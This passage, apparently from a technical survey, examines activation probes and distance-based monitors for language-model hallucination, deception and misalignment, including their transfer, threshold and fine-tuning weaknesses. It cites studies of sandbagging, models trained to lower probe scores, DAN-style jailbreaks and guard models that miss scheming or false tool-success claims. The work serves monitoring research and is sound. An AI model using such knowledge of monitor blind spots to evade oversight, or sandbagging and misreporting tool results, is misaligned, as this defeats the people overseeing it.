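A pooled score can exceed all three of its parts because AUROC compares every unreliable case with every reliable one, including cases from different tasks. The published precision and recall figures fit a test set of 150 responses per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. The task rule then catches 123 of 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others (12.1%). For a rule with only two possible scores, counting ties as half gives

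$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+0.544-0.121}{2}\approx 0.712$$

which matches the reported figure. Only 27% of the unreliable–reliable pairs in this test set come from the same task. The rule is right about 79% of the time on the other 73%, and ReDeEP about 80%, if its scores were the same in the pooled and separate tests. On pairs from the same task, ReDeEP averages about 0.55. So most of what looks like skill at spotting hallucinations could be skill at telling a business description from a summary.

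Task type is easy to find in the activations. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-2 7B to recognise the JSON task, and it had an AUROC of 1.0. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP relies on task type, but any method that reads activations could. An operator may well want to know that business descriptions are risky, but can learn this without a detector, and knowing it doesn't identify which description contains the invented WiFi.

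The probe scores 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks, so the activations also seem to contain some real signal, though it is much weaker than the pooled score suggests.

### From one dataset to another

To test whether that signal carries over, Dubanowska and colleagues had the models answer questions from SQuAD and used Llama-3 70B to compare the answers with reference answers. For Llama-2 7B, a linear probe trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.686 on SQuAD, while one trained on RAGTruth had 0.514. The SQuAD probe had 0.448 on RAGTruth. Probes also failed to transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks, with scores between 0.45 and 0.56. However, at the layer used for this test, they reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained for, so even a fall to chance would be small.

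The AUROC of 0.514 doesn't clearly show that the transferred probe lost its ability to rank answers. For many of the probes, the reported AUROC equals the reported recall to four decimal places (both are 0.6900 for question answering, for example). This would happen if the researchers had calculated the AUROC from the probes' yes-or-no labels and averaged recall over the two classes. An AUROC calculated that way depends on the threshold. The transferred probe also had an F1 of 0.33, which is the average F1 over two equally common classes when a detector gives every answer the same label. Some of the apparent collapse could therefore be a threshold shift, and an AUROC calculated from the probe's raw scores might have been higher.

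ReDeEP provides cleaner evidence. It isn't trained like a probe, but it needs a labelled dataset for choosing its settings. On Dolly, another collection of prompts with supplied text, its AUROC with Llama-3 8B was 0.622 when the settings were chosen on Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen on RAGTruth. With the RAGTruth settings, the correlation between its scores and the labels was −0.02. That correlation doesn't depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold would not help.

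More recent results are similar. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tries to improve linear probes by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input. These vectors make the model's activations easier to classify without changing its weights. Mrykhin and Malykh labelled the models' own answers to short factual questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA). When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the extra vectors helped in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, in one case raising the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868.

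They then trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third.

| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe, AUROC | With trainable vectors, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

All of these except 0.625 are close to chance. Mrykhin and Malykh regard only the TriviaQA result as clearly meaningful. Better performance on familiar data did not reliably carry over to new data, and the more elaborate detector did worse on the mathematics problems.

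*Grounding Probes* (2026) found better transfer. Its probes, trained only on RAGTruth, had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries, depending on the model that read the text. For three of the four models, the question-answering score was higher than on RAGTruth. But HaluEval's invented answers are unusually easy to spot, as Aiersilan's crude first-layer signal showed. The summary results are more informative, because RAGTruth also contains summaries and the probes' AUROCs still fell by 0.10 to 0.17.

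Transfer therefore does not always fail, and Dubanowska and colleagues allow that some combinations of datasets might work. Part of the difference in results could come from how the researchers fitted the probes. *Grounding Probes* found that, with a common default setting, its probes scored 0.09 to 0.20 higher on training data than on test data, a sign of overfitting. Choosing the penalty on large weights more carefully removed most of that gap. No study has checked whether the same adjustment would make the transfer to SQuAD succeed.

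### Different errors, different directions

One explanation for poor transfer is that "hallucination" covers several kinds of error, each with its own traces in the activations. Invented citations are a good test of this because one reference can have a correct title and a wrong year. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) checked each field of 108,000 references that nine models wrote from memory against a bibliographic database and, in doubtful cases, the web. Two experts agreed with the automatic verdict on 93% of a sample of 200.

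Five probes trained on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each covered one field and read only that field's tokens: authors, title, venue, year or DOI (a document's permanent identifier). No research topic appeared in both the training and test data. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field, and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. That may be right, but each probe was also trained on a different kind of token, and weights fitted to people's names might not work on digits. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, and its score fell slightly in later layers, from 0.83 to 0.79. At layer 2 the model has done little more than encode the number, so this probe may partly have learned which years tend to be wrong. Either way, a citation checker would need training data for every field, since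 a probe trained on authors is almost useless for DOIs.

A similar gap appears between domains of knowledge. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) studied six domains, using detectors built from individual neurons instead of directions. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lying did not transfer to those five. Probes trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28, so they usually rated false statements as more truthful than true ones.

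A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. So there is a direction that works for many kinds of falsehood, but training on one kind doesn't necessarily find it. This result doesn't show whether the combined direction would work on a kind of falsehood the probe wasn't trained on.

### Why unanswerable questions transferred better

Lavi and colleagues' unanswerability direction kept most of its ranking ability on new datasets, which seems to conflict with these findings, but their task was much narrower. All four of their main datasets pose the same problem under the same instruction, with different topics and passages but nearly the same type of error. They also always take the score at the same point, just before the reply.

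RAGTruth's label covers unsupported details anywhere in a long response, but Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe reads a single activation at the end. In Mrykhin and Malykh's test, one direction would have to detect errors in factual recall and arithmetic as well as wrong choices among medical options.

*Rift* (2026) tested whether a linear probe for deception in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct transfers between subjects when the format stays the same. After training on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. These perfect scores could come from a general sign of lying or from something in the shared format. The study did not test other formats.

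A shared format doesn't guarantee transfer, since the citation probes failed to transfer between fields taken from the same references in the same format. A narrow target doesn't guarantee it either. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a direction computed as the difference in means between prompts that present a situation as a test and prompts that describe the same situation without saying so. On realistic conversations that never mention testing, the direction's score was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with a tool that summarises activations in words. Neither method is known to be right about when the model suspects a test, so the disagreement doesn't show how accurate the direction was. But moving from explicit statements to implicit cues is a large change, even for a single concept.

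Lavi and colleagues' own results fit this pattern, since their direction still performed poorly on questions with false assumptions after they reset the threshold. Nobody has varied the type of error, the prompt format and the task one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

### Can a detector ignore the parts that don't transfer?

If a direction fails because it includes features specific to its training data, removing those features might help. Yoo and Skapars tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), using deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader who may conceal insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm it, and the third involves sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below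 its ability.

Their method starts with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They kept the top 100. If the columns of a matrix $U_S$ are some subset $S$ of these components, the probe sees only the reduced activation

$$z = U_S^{\top}h$$

and can't use anything outside that subset. The question is which components to keep.

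To find out how well the probe could transfer, they used a greedy search. It started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, stopping after an average of 8 to 15. The search used labels from the target dataset to choose components, but the probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The result is therefore an upper bound on transfer, and the search can't be run on a dataset without labels.

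They also tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how likely it was to generalise. The subset consisted of the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs.

| Test data | All dimensions, AUROC | 19 rated components, AUROC | Greedy search, AUROC |
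| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The rated components closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search for the insider-trading report but only 25% for sandbagging. On the confirmation task, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Keeping the 19 components with the most variation did much worse on the two harder datasets, so the benefit doesn't come just from using fewer dimensions. The original probe relied most on the features that did not transfer, and keeping the components it weighted most heavily gave no improvement.

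This is encouraging because it suggests that poor transfer can come from choosing the wrong direction rather than from missing information. But the study is small, with one model and one source dataset. It is also about deception, so we don't know whether the method would help with honest mistakes.

### When the threshold fails for another reason

The scores in Lavi and colleagues' study shifted between datasets, which made the old thresholds unsuitable. Even without such a shift, a change in the base rate (the share of answers that are unreliable) can make a threshold unsuitable, because the best threshold depends on that rate.

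In the invented example at the start of this section, unreliable answers average 2 and reliable ones average 0. If a share $p$ of answers is unreliable, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is

$$t = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With equal numbers of reliable and unreliable answers, this threshold is 1. It falls to about −0.3 if 93% of answers are unreliable and rises to about 2.8 if only 2.5% are. A threshold of −0.3 would flag roughly 61% of the reliable answers, which causes few false alarms when reliable answers are rare but many when nearly all answers are reliable.

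*HalluScan* (2026) found this problem in practice. Hallucinations made up 93% of its scientific cases and 2.5% of its common-sense cases. For each of six detection methods, it chose the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it in another. Thresholds from the scientific domain gave an average F1 of about 0.06 on common sense, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer. The methods may still have ranked the answers well, which F1 alone doesn't measure.

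### Text that another model wrote

Operators often can't see the activations of the model whose answers they want to check, for example when a company offers it only as a paid service. They can instead give the finished text to a second model and read that model's activations. *Grounding Probes* takes this approach. Mrykhin and Malykh also tested it on TriviaQA with three sizes of Qwen3 and with Gemma 3 12B. They trained each detector on its own model's answers and applied it to answers from the others.

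Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But for any given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one based on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, even when a different model had written them. This is plausibly because a larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. Its activations would then reflect its own assessment of whether an answer is right, instead of the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, and the detector would miss errors that both models make.

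This success is surprising given Lee and colleagues' pilot, in which a direction built from a dataset's answers did no better than chance on the model's own answers. Mrykhin and Malykh instead built detectors from a model's own answers and applied them to other models' answers. Two models' trivia errors probably resemble each other more than a model's errors resemble the misconceptions that people compiled for TruthfulQA.

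A detector trained on one model may not work in another. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of trained detector across Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, in versions with about 8 billion parameters and activations of the same length. All three kinds worked well in the model they came from but were close to random in the others. This is expected because each model develops its own coordinates during training. The thousandth number in a Llama activation has no particular relation to the thousandth number in a Qwen activation, so a direction must be extracted separately for each model.

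### After compression or fine-tuning

Updating a single model changes its coordinates less drastically. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of how this affects detectors. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied the same probes after various updates to the models. The probes were meant to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it makes a harmful request, whether it involves high stakes, whether it contains personal information, and whether the request is unsafe or only sounds unsafe.

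Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, either as a separate add-on or merged into the weights. Still others used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model already compressed to 4 bits. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a score below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
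| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and apparently it keeps the activations much the same too. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample, but the main fine-tuning results rest on only eight separately trained add-ons, so the exact percentages are less certain than you might expect from the large total.

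The effect depended heavily on the property. Across all updates, 57% of the combinations for personal information had a big drop, compared with 8% for unsafe requests. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the features this probe used. But training a related behaviour doesn't always damage a detector, since the probe for unsafe requests stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusal and safety.

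A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger practical loss. For high stakes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. That comparison allows a new threshold after each update, so a detector with a fixed threshold could do worse.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a similar result under harsher conditions, in models fine-tuned to lower the scores of harmfulness and dishonesty detectors. New linear probes still had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models.

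### Repairing a direction without new labels

Duan also repaired old probes without labelled data. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, giving pairs of activations $h$ and $h'$, and fits a matrix $A$ so that $Ah'$ is close to $h$. The old direction $w$ then reads the converted activation:

$$w\cdot(Ah') = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h'$$

The right side shows that this is the same as using a new direction, $A^{\top}w$, on the updated model. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan's definition of a repair is generous, since it requires recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the results exceeded that requirement. For personal information, the repaired scores were 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs made the scores worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt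 with itself.

Detectors of wrong answers are harder to carry over to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model gets wrong. Duan's labels stay valid because a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful before and after fine-tuning. For wrong answers, a matrix that converts new activations into old ones may produce a score for whether the old model would have erred. In a smaller test, AUROC also fell more for probes applied to the response (by 0.082) than for probes applied to the prompt (by 0.030), and a detector of wrong answers has to use the response.

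### When to extract a direction again

Anthropic's concern about changed models is different from Duan's. According to the system card passage quoted in *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, features' causal effects changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, which made it difficult to explain changes in behaviour just by how active a feature was. The passage is about how features affect behaviour and doesn't measure how well they detect anything.

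Suppose post-training makes the later layers of the made-up model, with its spelling, novelty and apology directions, stop using the novelty direction. The novelty score would still identify invented places as well as before, but it would no longer predict whether the model will decline to answer, so it would no longer be useful for predicting fabricated answers.

According to the post, a companion experiment, *Fine-Tuning Silently Breaks Linear Safety Monitors*, found the same split between detection and ablation, but the post gives no figures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers more specific evidence that post-training can rearrange directions. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of falsehood were significantly more similar in base models, which have had no post-training, than in the chat models made from them. A lie detector that catches sycophantic lies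 in the base model might therefore miss them in the chat model.

Directions change faster at some stages of training than at others. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, which follows directions for harmful content through the training of the open model OLMo, found the largest reorganisation fairly early in pretraining. Directions from late in pretraining could still steer the instruction-tuned model, which is evidence of some continuity but doesn't show that they would still detect harmful content accurately.

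A different model always needs a new direction. After quantization, a quick check on labelled examples is probably enough. After any fine-tuning, the operator should measure the detector's AUROC again before changing the threshold. If the AUROC hasn't fallen, a new threshold is enough. If it has, the operator needs to realign the direction or extract it again. For a detector of wrong answers, even that measurement requires newly labelled answers from the updated model. The same order of checks works for a new task on an unchanged model, except that Duan's matrix can't help there, because the model's activations for any given text haven't changed.

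## Can a direction recognise off-distribution inputs and outputs?

Detectors often fail on new kinds of data, so an operator would like a warning when an input or an answer is off-distribution. A projection score can't reliably provide one, because it measures activations along a single direction, and an unfamiliar activation can differ from the reference data along any of thousands of others.

### How much a single projection misses

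Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and on familiar inputs each dimension follows an independent Gaussian distribution with variance 1. An unfamiliar input adds a shift of length 64 in a random direction.

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±1/64 with the detector's direction, because $\sqrt{4096}=64$. The shift has length 64, so it changes the projection score by about 64 × 1/64 = 1, which is one standard deviation of the score across familiar inputs.

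The squared distance from the mean adds up the squared deviations in every dimension. On familiar inputs it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 4096}\approx 90.5$. The shift adds its own squared length, so the new average is

$$4096+64^2=8192$$

which is about 45 standard deviations higher. If both thresholds allow 1% false positives, the projection score catches about 5% of these shifts and the distance catches practically all of them.

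The comparison comes out the other way when the shift points along the detector's direction. A shift of length 5 in that direction moves the projection score by five standard deviations, but it adds only 25 to the squared distance, less than a third of a standard deviation. The distance includes noise from 4,095 dimensions where nothing has changed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give the general rule for a shift $\alpha v$ in a known direction, when variation is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. The best detector is the covariance-corrected projection $h\cdot\Sigma^{-1}v$, and the shift moves it by

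$$\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

standard deviations. A projection therefore suits a change that someone has anticipated, and a distance suits one that nobody has.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 96 of the 4,096 dimensions have variance 1,000 and the rest have variance 1. The squared distance then averages 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 13,900, and the same random shift raises it by only 0.3 standard deviations. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the distance brings the increase back to about 44 standard deviations.

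Even after rescaling, some texts may produce larger deviations than others in all dimensions at once. If the overall size of the deviation varies by about 10% from text to text, the standard deviation of the squared distance in the original example rises from 90.5 to about 820, so the shift raises the squared distance by only 5 standard deviations instead of 45. Real shifts also don't point in random directions. If an unfamiliar input moves the activation by 64 along one of the dimensions with variance 1,000, it adds only about 4 to the rescaled squared distance.

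### Mahalanobis distance and the difficulty of estimating it

Mahalanobis distance does this rescaling and also takes account of correlations between dimensions. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of the reference data, it is

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (41, −31) had the same projection score as the average reliable answer, (1, −1). With variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, its Mahalanobis distance from that average is $\sqrt{40^2/1+30^2/4}\approx 42.7$. If the scatter of reliable answers is Gaussian, 95% of them lie within a distance of 2.45.

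$\Sigma$ is easy to estimate in two dimensions but hard in 4,096. With fewer than 4,097 reference examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With 5,000 it has one, but the distances it gives are badly misleading. The reference examples have an average squared distance of about 4,095, while new examples of the same kind average about 22,700. This happens because the inverse exaggerates every direction that happened to vary little in the sample. A threshold taken from the reference examples would therefore flag all ordinary new text. Even with 41,000 examples, new ordinary text averages about 11% higher than the reference examples, a difference of five standard deviations. The threshold therefore has to come from examples that were not used to estimate $\Sigma$.

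Researchers also simplify the estimate of $\Sigma$. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ before inverting it, much like the shrinkage used to correct projection scores. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the leading principal components that together account for 40% of the variance. Other researchers ignore correlations and use only the variance of each dimension.

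All of these make the distance less sensitive to some changes. For example, a detector that drops a principal component can't detect a change along it. A single projection has the same weakness on a larger scale. Familiar data also vary little along the dropped components, so even a modest change there may be a good sign of something new.

### Steered activations as a test case

Steering is a convenient way to test both kinds of alarm because the researcher knows exactly how far each activation has moved and in which direction.

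Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The training used difference-in-means vectors for 500 concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the injections on 121 new concepts, and none of the seven gave false alarms on unmodified runs. They then injected vectors built by other methods, rescaled to the same average length.

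| How the vector was built | Cosine with the difference in means | Injections reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The vectors had equal lengths, so the differences must come from their directions. The fine-tuned models had learned to detect vectors like those in their training data and almost nothing else. No method in the comparison gave a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so it's unclear at what cosine detection starts to fail.

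The training also encouraged this narrowness. One in eight training examples contained a random vector, and the study counts ignoring such a vector as correct. That explains the zero for random directions, and it may have taught the models to dismiss other unfamiliar vectors as noise. The experiment therefore shows how a directional detector behaves, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to report unfamiliar changes in general.

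One direction did cover many concepts in Gemma 2 9B. The effects of different concept vectors became more aligned with it through the later layers, with their cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vectors were added, to about 0.75 at layer 41. A single projection at the end of the network could therefore detect "London" and hundreds of other concepts, but only because the layers in between had aligned their effects. A distance alarm might have caught some of the vectors that the models missed, though the study did not test one.

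Vogels and colleagues use distance to prevent off-distribution activations instead of detecting them. Too strong a push can make a model write nonsense, and the right strength varies from input to input. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, collects activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour and finds the distance $\epsilon$ that contains 95% of them. For each new activation, it then chooses the largest $\alpha$ for which

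$$D(h+\alpha v)\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ is measured after reducing the activations to their principal components. If no $\alpha$ brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

The activation (3, 2) from the two-dimensional example shows how this works. To steer it towards the reliable answers, we subtract $v$ = (3, 4) $\alpha$ times, and its squared distance from their average becomes

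$$(2-3\alpha)^2+\frac{(3-4\alpha)^2}{4}=13\alpha^2-18\alpha+6.25$$

The limit on squared distance is 2.45² ≈ 6, so the activation starts just outside it. Subtracting $v$ once brings the activation well inside. The method would allow a push of at most $\alpha$ ≈ 1.37. Subtracting $v$ twice would give a squared distance of 22.25, far outside the limit on the other side.

In tests on six models, Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with MERA, which sets the steering strength from a probe and has no such limit. On prompts about refusal, the perplexity of MERA's text ranged from 4.4 to 27.5, and some of it was repeated fragments. With In-Distribution Steering, perplexity stayed between 3.4 and 7.9. Its average push in Gemma 2 2B was also smaller, at 0.12 compared with 0.28 for MERA. When steering the same model's preference for immediate rewards, In-Distribution Steering pushed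 slightly harder than MERA, and both produced fluent text.

This fits the idea that leaving the familiar region causes the nonsense, but the evidence is indirect because the two methods differ in more than the limit. Steering with a small fixed strength also kept the text fluent without measuring any distance, although it usually changed behaviour less.

The 95% limit would need changes before it could serve as an alarm. It is set so that 5% of ordinary activations lie outside it, so checking every token of a 200-token answer would produce about ten false alarms at each layer. The reference activations also come from the last token of a prompt, and tokens in the middle of an answer may be far from them for harmless reasons.

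### Can distance reveal an unusual way of answering?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses such alarms more broadly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as detecting that an unusual internal mechanism is active, without first having to understand it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with a known anomaly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set (Alice and others) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a second set (Bob and others). They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four names from Alice's set. The test used hard questions with new names from both sets, so all the test prompts were somewhat unfamiliar, and the detector had to rank those with names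 from Bob's set as more anomalous.

Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 in Mistral and 0.741 in Llama across all the kinds of detector in the study, but its AUROC varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

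The population task had a flaw that may have hurt the detectors. With Alice-type names, the correct answer was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on the hard ones, so the ordinary test cases were far from the reference data. The sentiment result is harder to explain. Johnston and colleagues confirmed that the behaviour on this task differed strongly between the two types of name, yet the detectors barely picked up the difference.

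More elaborate detectors didn't help much. Mahalanobis distance scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from a method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours, and at 0.99 with a count of newly active features in a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features). *MAD research update 2* from EleutherAI, where Johnston works, also found that sparse autoencoder features did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance. Detectors seem to succeed or fail together, depending on how well the two kinds of prompt are already separated in the activations.

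Johnston and colleagues also compared the distance with a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, much as one would build a detector of wrong answers. In Mistral, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.642, well below the distance's 0.816, and scored 0.447 on addition. Following Bob's rule of thumb evidently doesn't resemble stating a misconception in the model's activations. The distance had the advantage of requiring no prior knowledge of the anomaly.

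But in Mistral, the distance detected Bob-type prompts at least as well when their answers were correct as when they were wrong. The average AUROC was 0.828 when Bob's rule gave the right answer and 0.790 when Alice's and Bob's answers differed. Detecting prompts with correct answers is useful to someone investigating unusual mechanisms, but these are false positives for someone checking answers.

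### When unfamiliar cases score as more familiar

A distance can be worse than uninformative. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) measured how activations change across the layers of small language models and summarised these changes for each text in nine numbers. He fitted a Mahalanobis-type distance to normal texts and tested whether abnormal texts of similar length were further away. He also trained a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples of both.

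| Abnormal texts | Distance, AUROC | Linear classifier, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |

The numbers contained information about which texts were abnormal, but the distance had a slight tendency to rank normal texts as more abnormal than the abnormal ones. For toxic conversations, the uncertainty was large enough that the true value could be just above 0.5. However, a new test on toxic comments, with the method fixed in advance, gave 0.467 (95% confidence interval 0.448 to 0.487), and another on ironic tweets gave 0.435.

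Saghir explains the reversal by splitting the average squared distance of a group into two parts. If the group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, then

$$\text{average of }D^2=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the entries on the diagonal. The first part measures how far the centre of the group has moved, and the second how widely its members scatter. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the shift added 4,096 through the first part, and the second stayed at 4,096 because the scatter didn't change.

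Now suppose that an unfamiliar group has moved by 32 but has a variance of only 0.5 in each dimension. Its average squared distance is 32² + 2048 = 3072, which is less than the 4,096 for familiar inputs, so the detector rates the unfamiliar group as more normal. Similarly, the toxic and hateful texts had centres further from the reference but less scatter around them. Saghir then moved the abnormal points away from or towards their own centre until their scatter matched that of the normal points. Spreading out the hate speech raised its AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam was originally more scattered than the normal texts, which had helped the detector, and reducing its scatter lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

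Reversing the score whenever it falls below 0.5 isn't a general solution, because we need labelled examples of the unfamiliar cases to know when that happens. The score also doesn't always fall below 0.5. In ten earlier datasets that Saghir checked, five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. His nine summary numbers also leave out most of each activation, so a distance measured in the full activation space might behave differently.

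Differences in text length can also make a detector look better than it is. On spam, a different distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.919 on the original texts but only 0.530 when Saghir compared normal and abnormal texts of similar length. Length can confound a difference in means in the same way. Results also vary a great deal between kinds of text. *NLP-ADBench* tested 19 anomaly-detection algorithms on eight text datasets and found none that was best on all of them.

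### Familiar errors and harmless novelty

A distance-based detector will miss a confident error like "Sydney" if the activations are similar to those for a correct answer, and it may flag a good answer in an unusual language.

Prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules show a milder form of this problem. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how unusual the changes between a model's layers are compared with 200 ordinary examples. Across four models, the method flagged 92–100% of "DAN" (Do Anything Now) style prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. This role-play framing was easier to detect than plainly worded harmful requests, at least in the smaller models. The method flagged only 27% of the plain requests in Llama 3, but 92% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

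The most thorough test of both problems is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They start with a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find new ones to test them on, so Feng and colleagues train their own on a narrow set of conversations and test it on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out. Some of these are unreliable outputs, such as flattering agreement with a user's false beliefs or a claim that a failed software call succeeded.

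They also fit a Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations, and add it to the guard model's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda D(x)$$

They use the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the choice requires no examples of the new failures. The threshold allows 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, the two scores flagged these shares of each test set:

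| Test set | Guard model alone | With distance added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Adding the distance to the guard model increased detection of all seven new failures. Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, or to 45.7% with perplexity also included. Those averages include familiar unsafe conversations, 90.8% of which the guard model caught on its own. Over the seven new failures, the average rose from 31% to 38%, or to 39% with perplexity. The gain is useful, but the combined monitor still misses most of the new failures.

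In the last two rows of the table, the same score flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations and almost none of the insecure code, so unfamiliarity can be a poor sign of danger. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data, which would make some new failures look familiar. The guard model was trained to judge harmful conversations, so its activations for insecure code may have been much like those for any other answer.

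Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection of unsafe conversations. Covariance depends on squared deviations, so a few very distant examples can greatly increase the estimated variance in their direction. The distance measure then gives that direction less weight. This fix needs few examples, but someone must first identify each unfamiliar but harmless kind of input. It could also make the detector less sensitive to harmful Swahili conversations, which the benchmark does not include.

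### When a projection and a distance are worth combining

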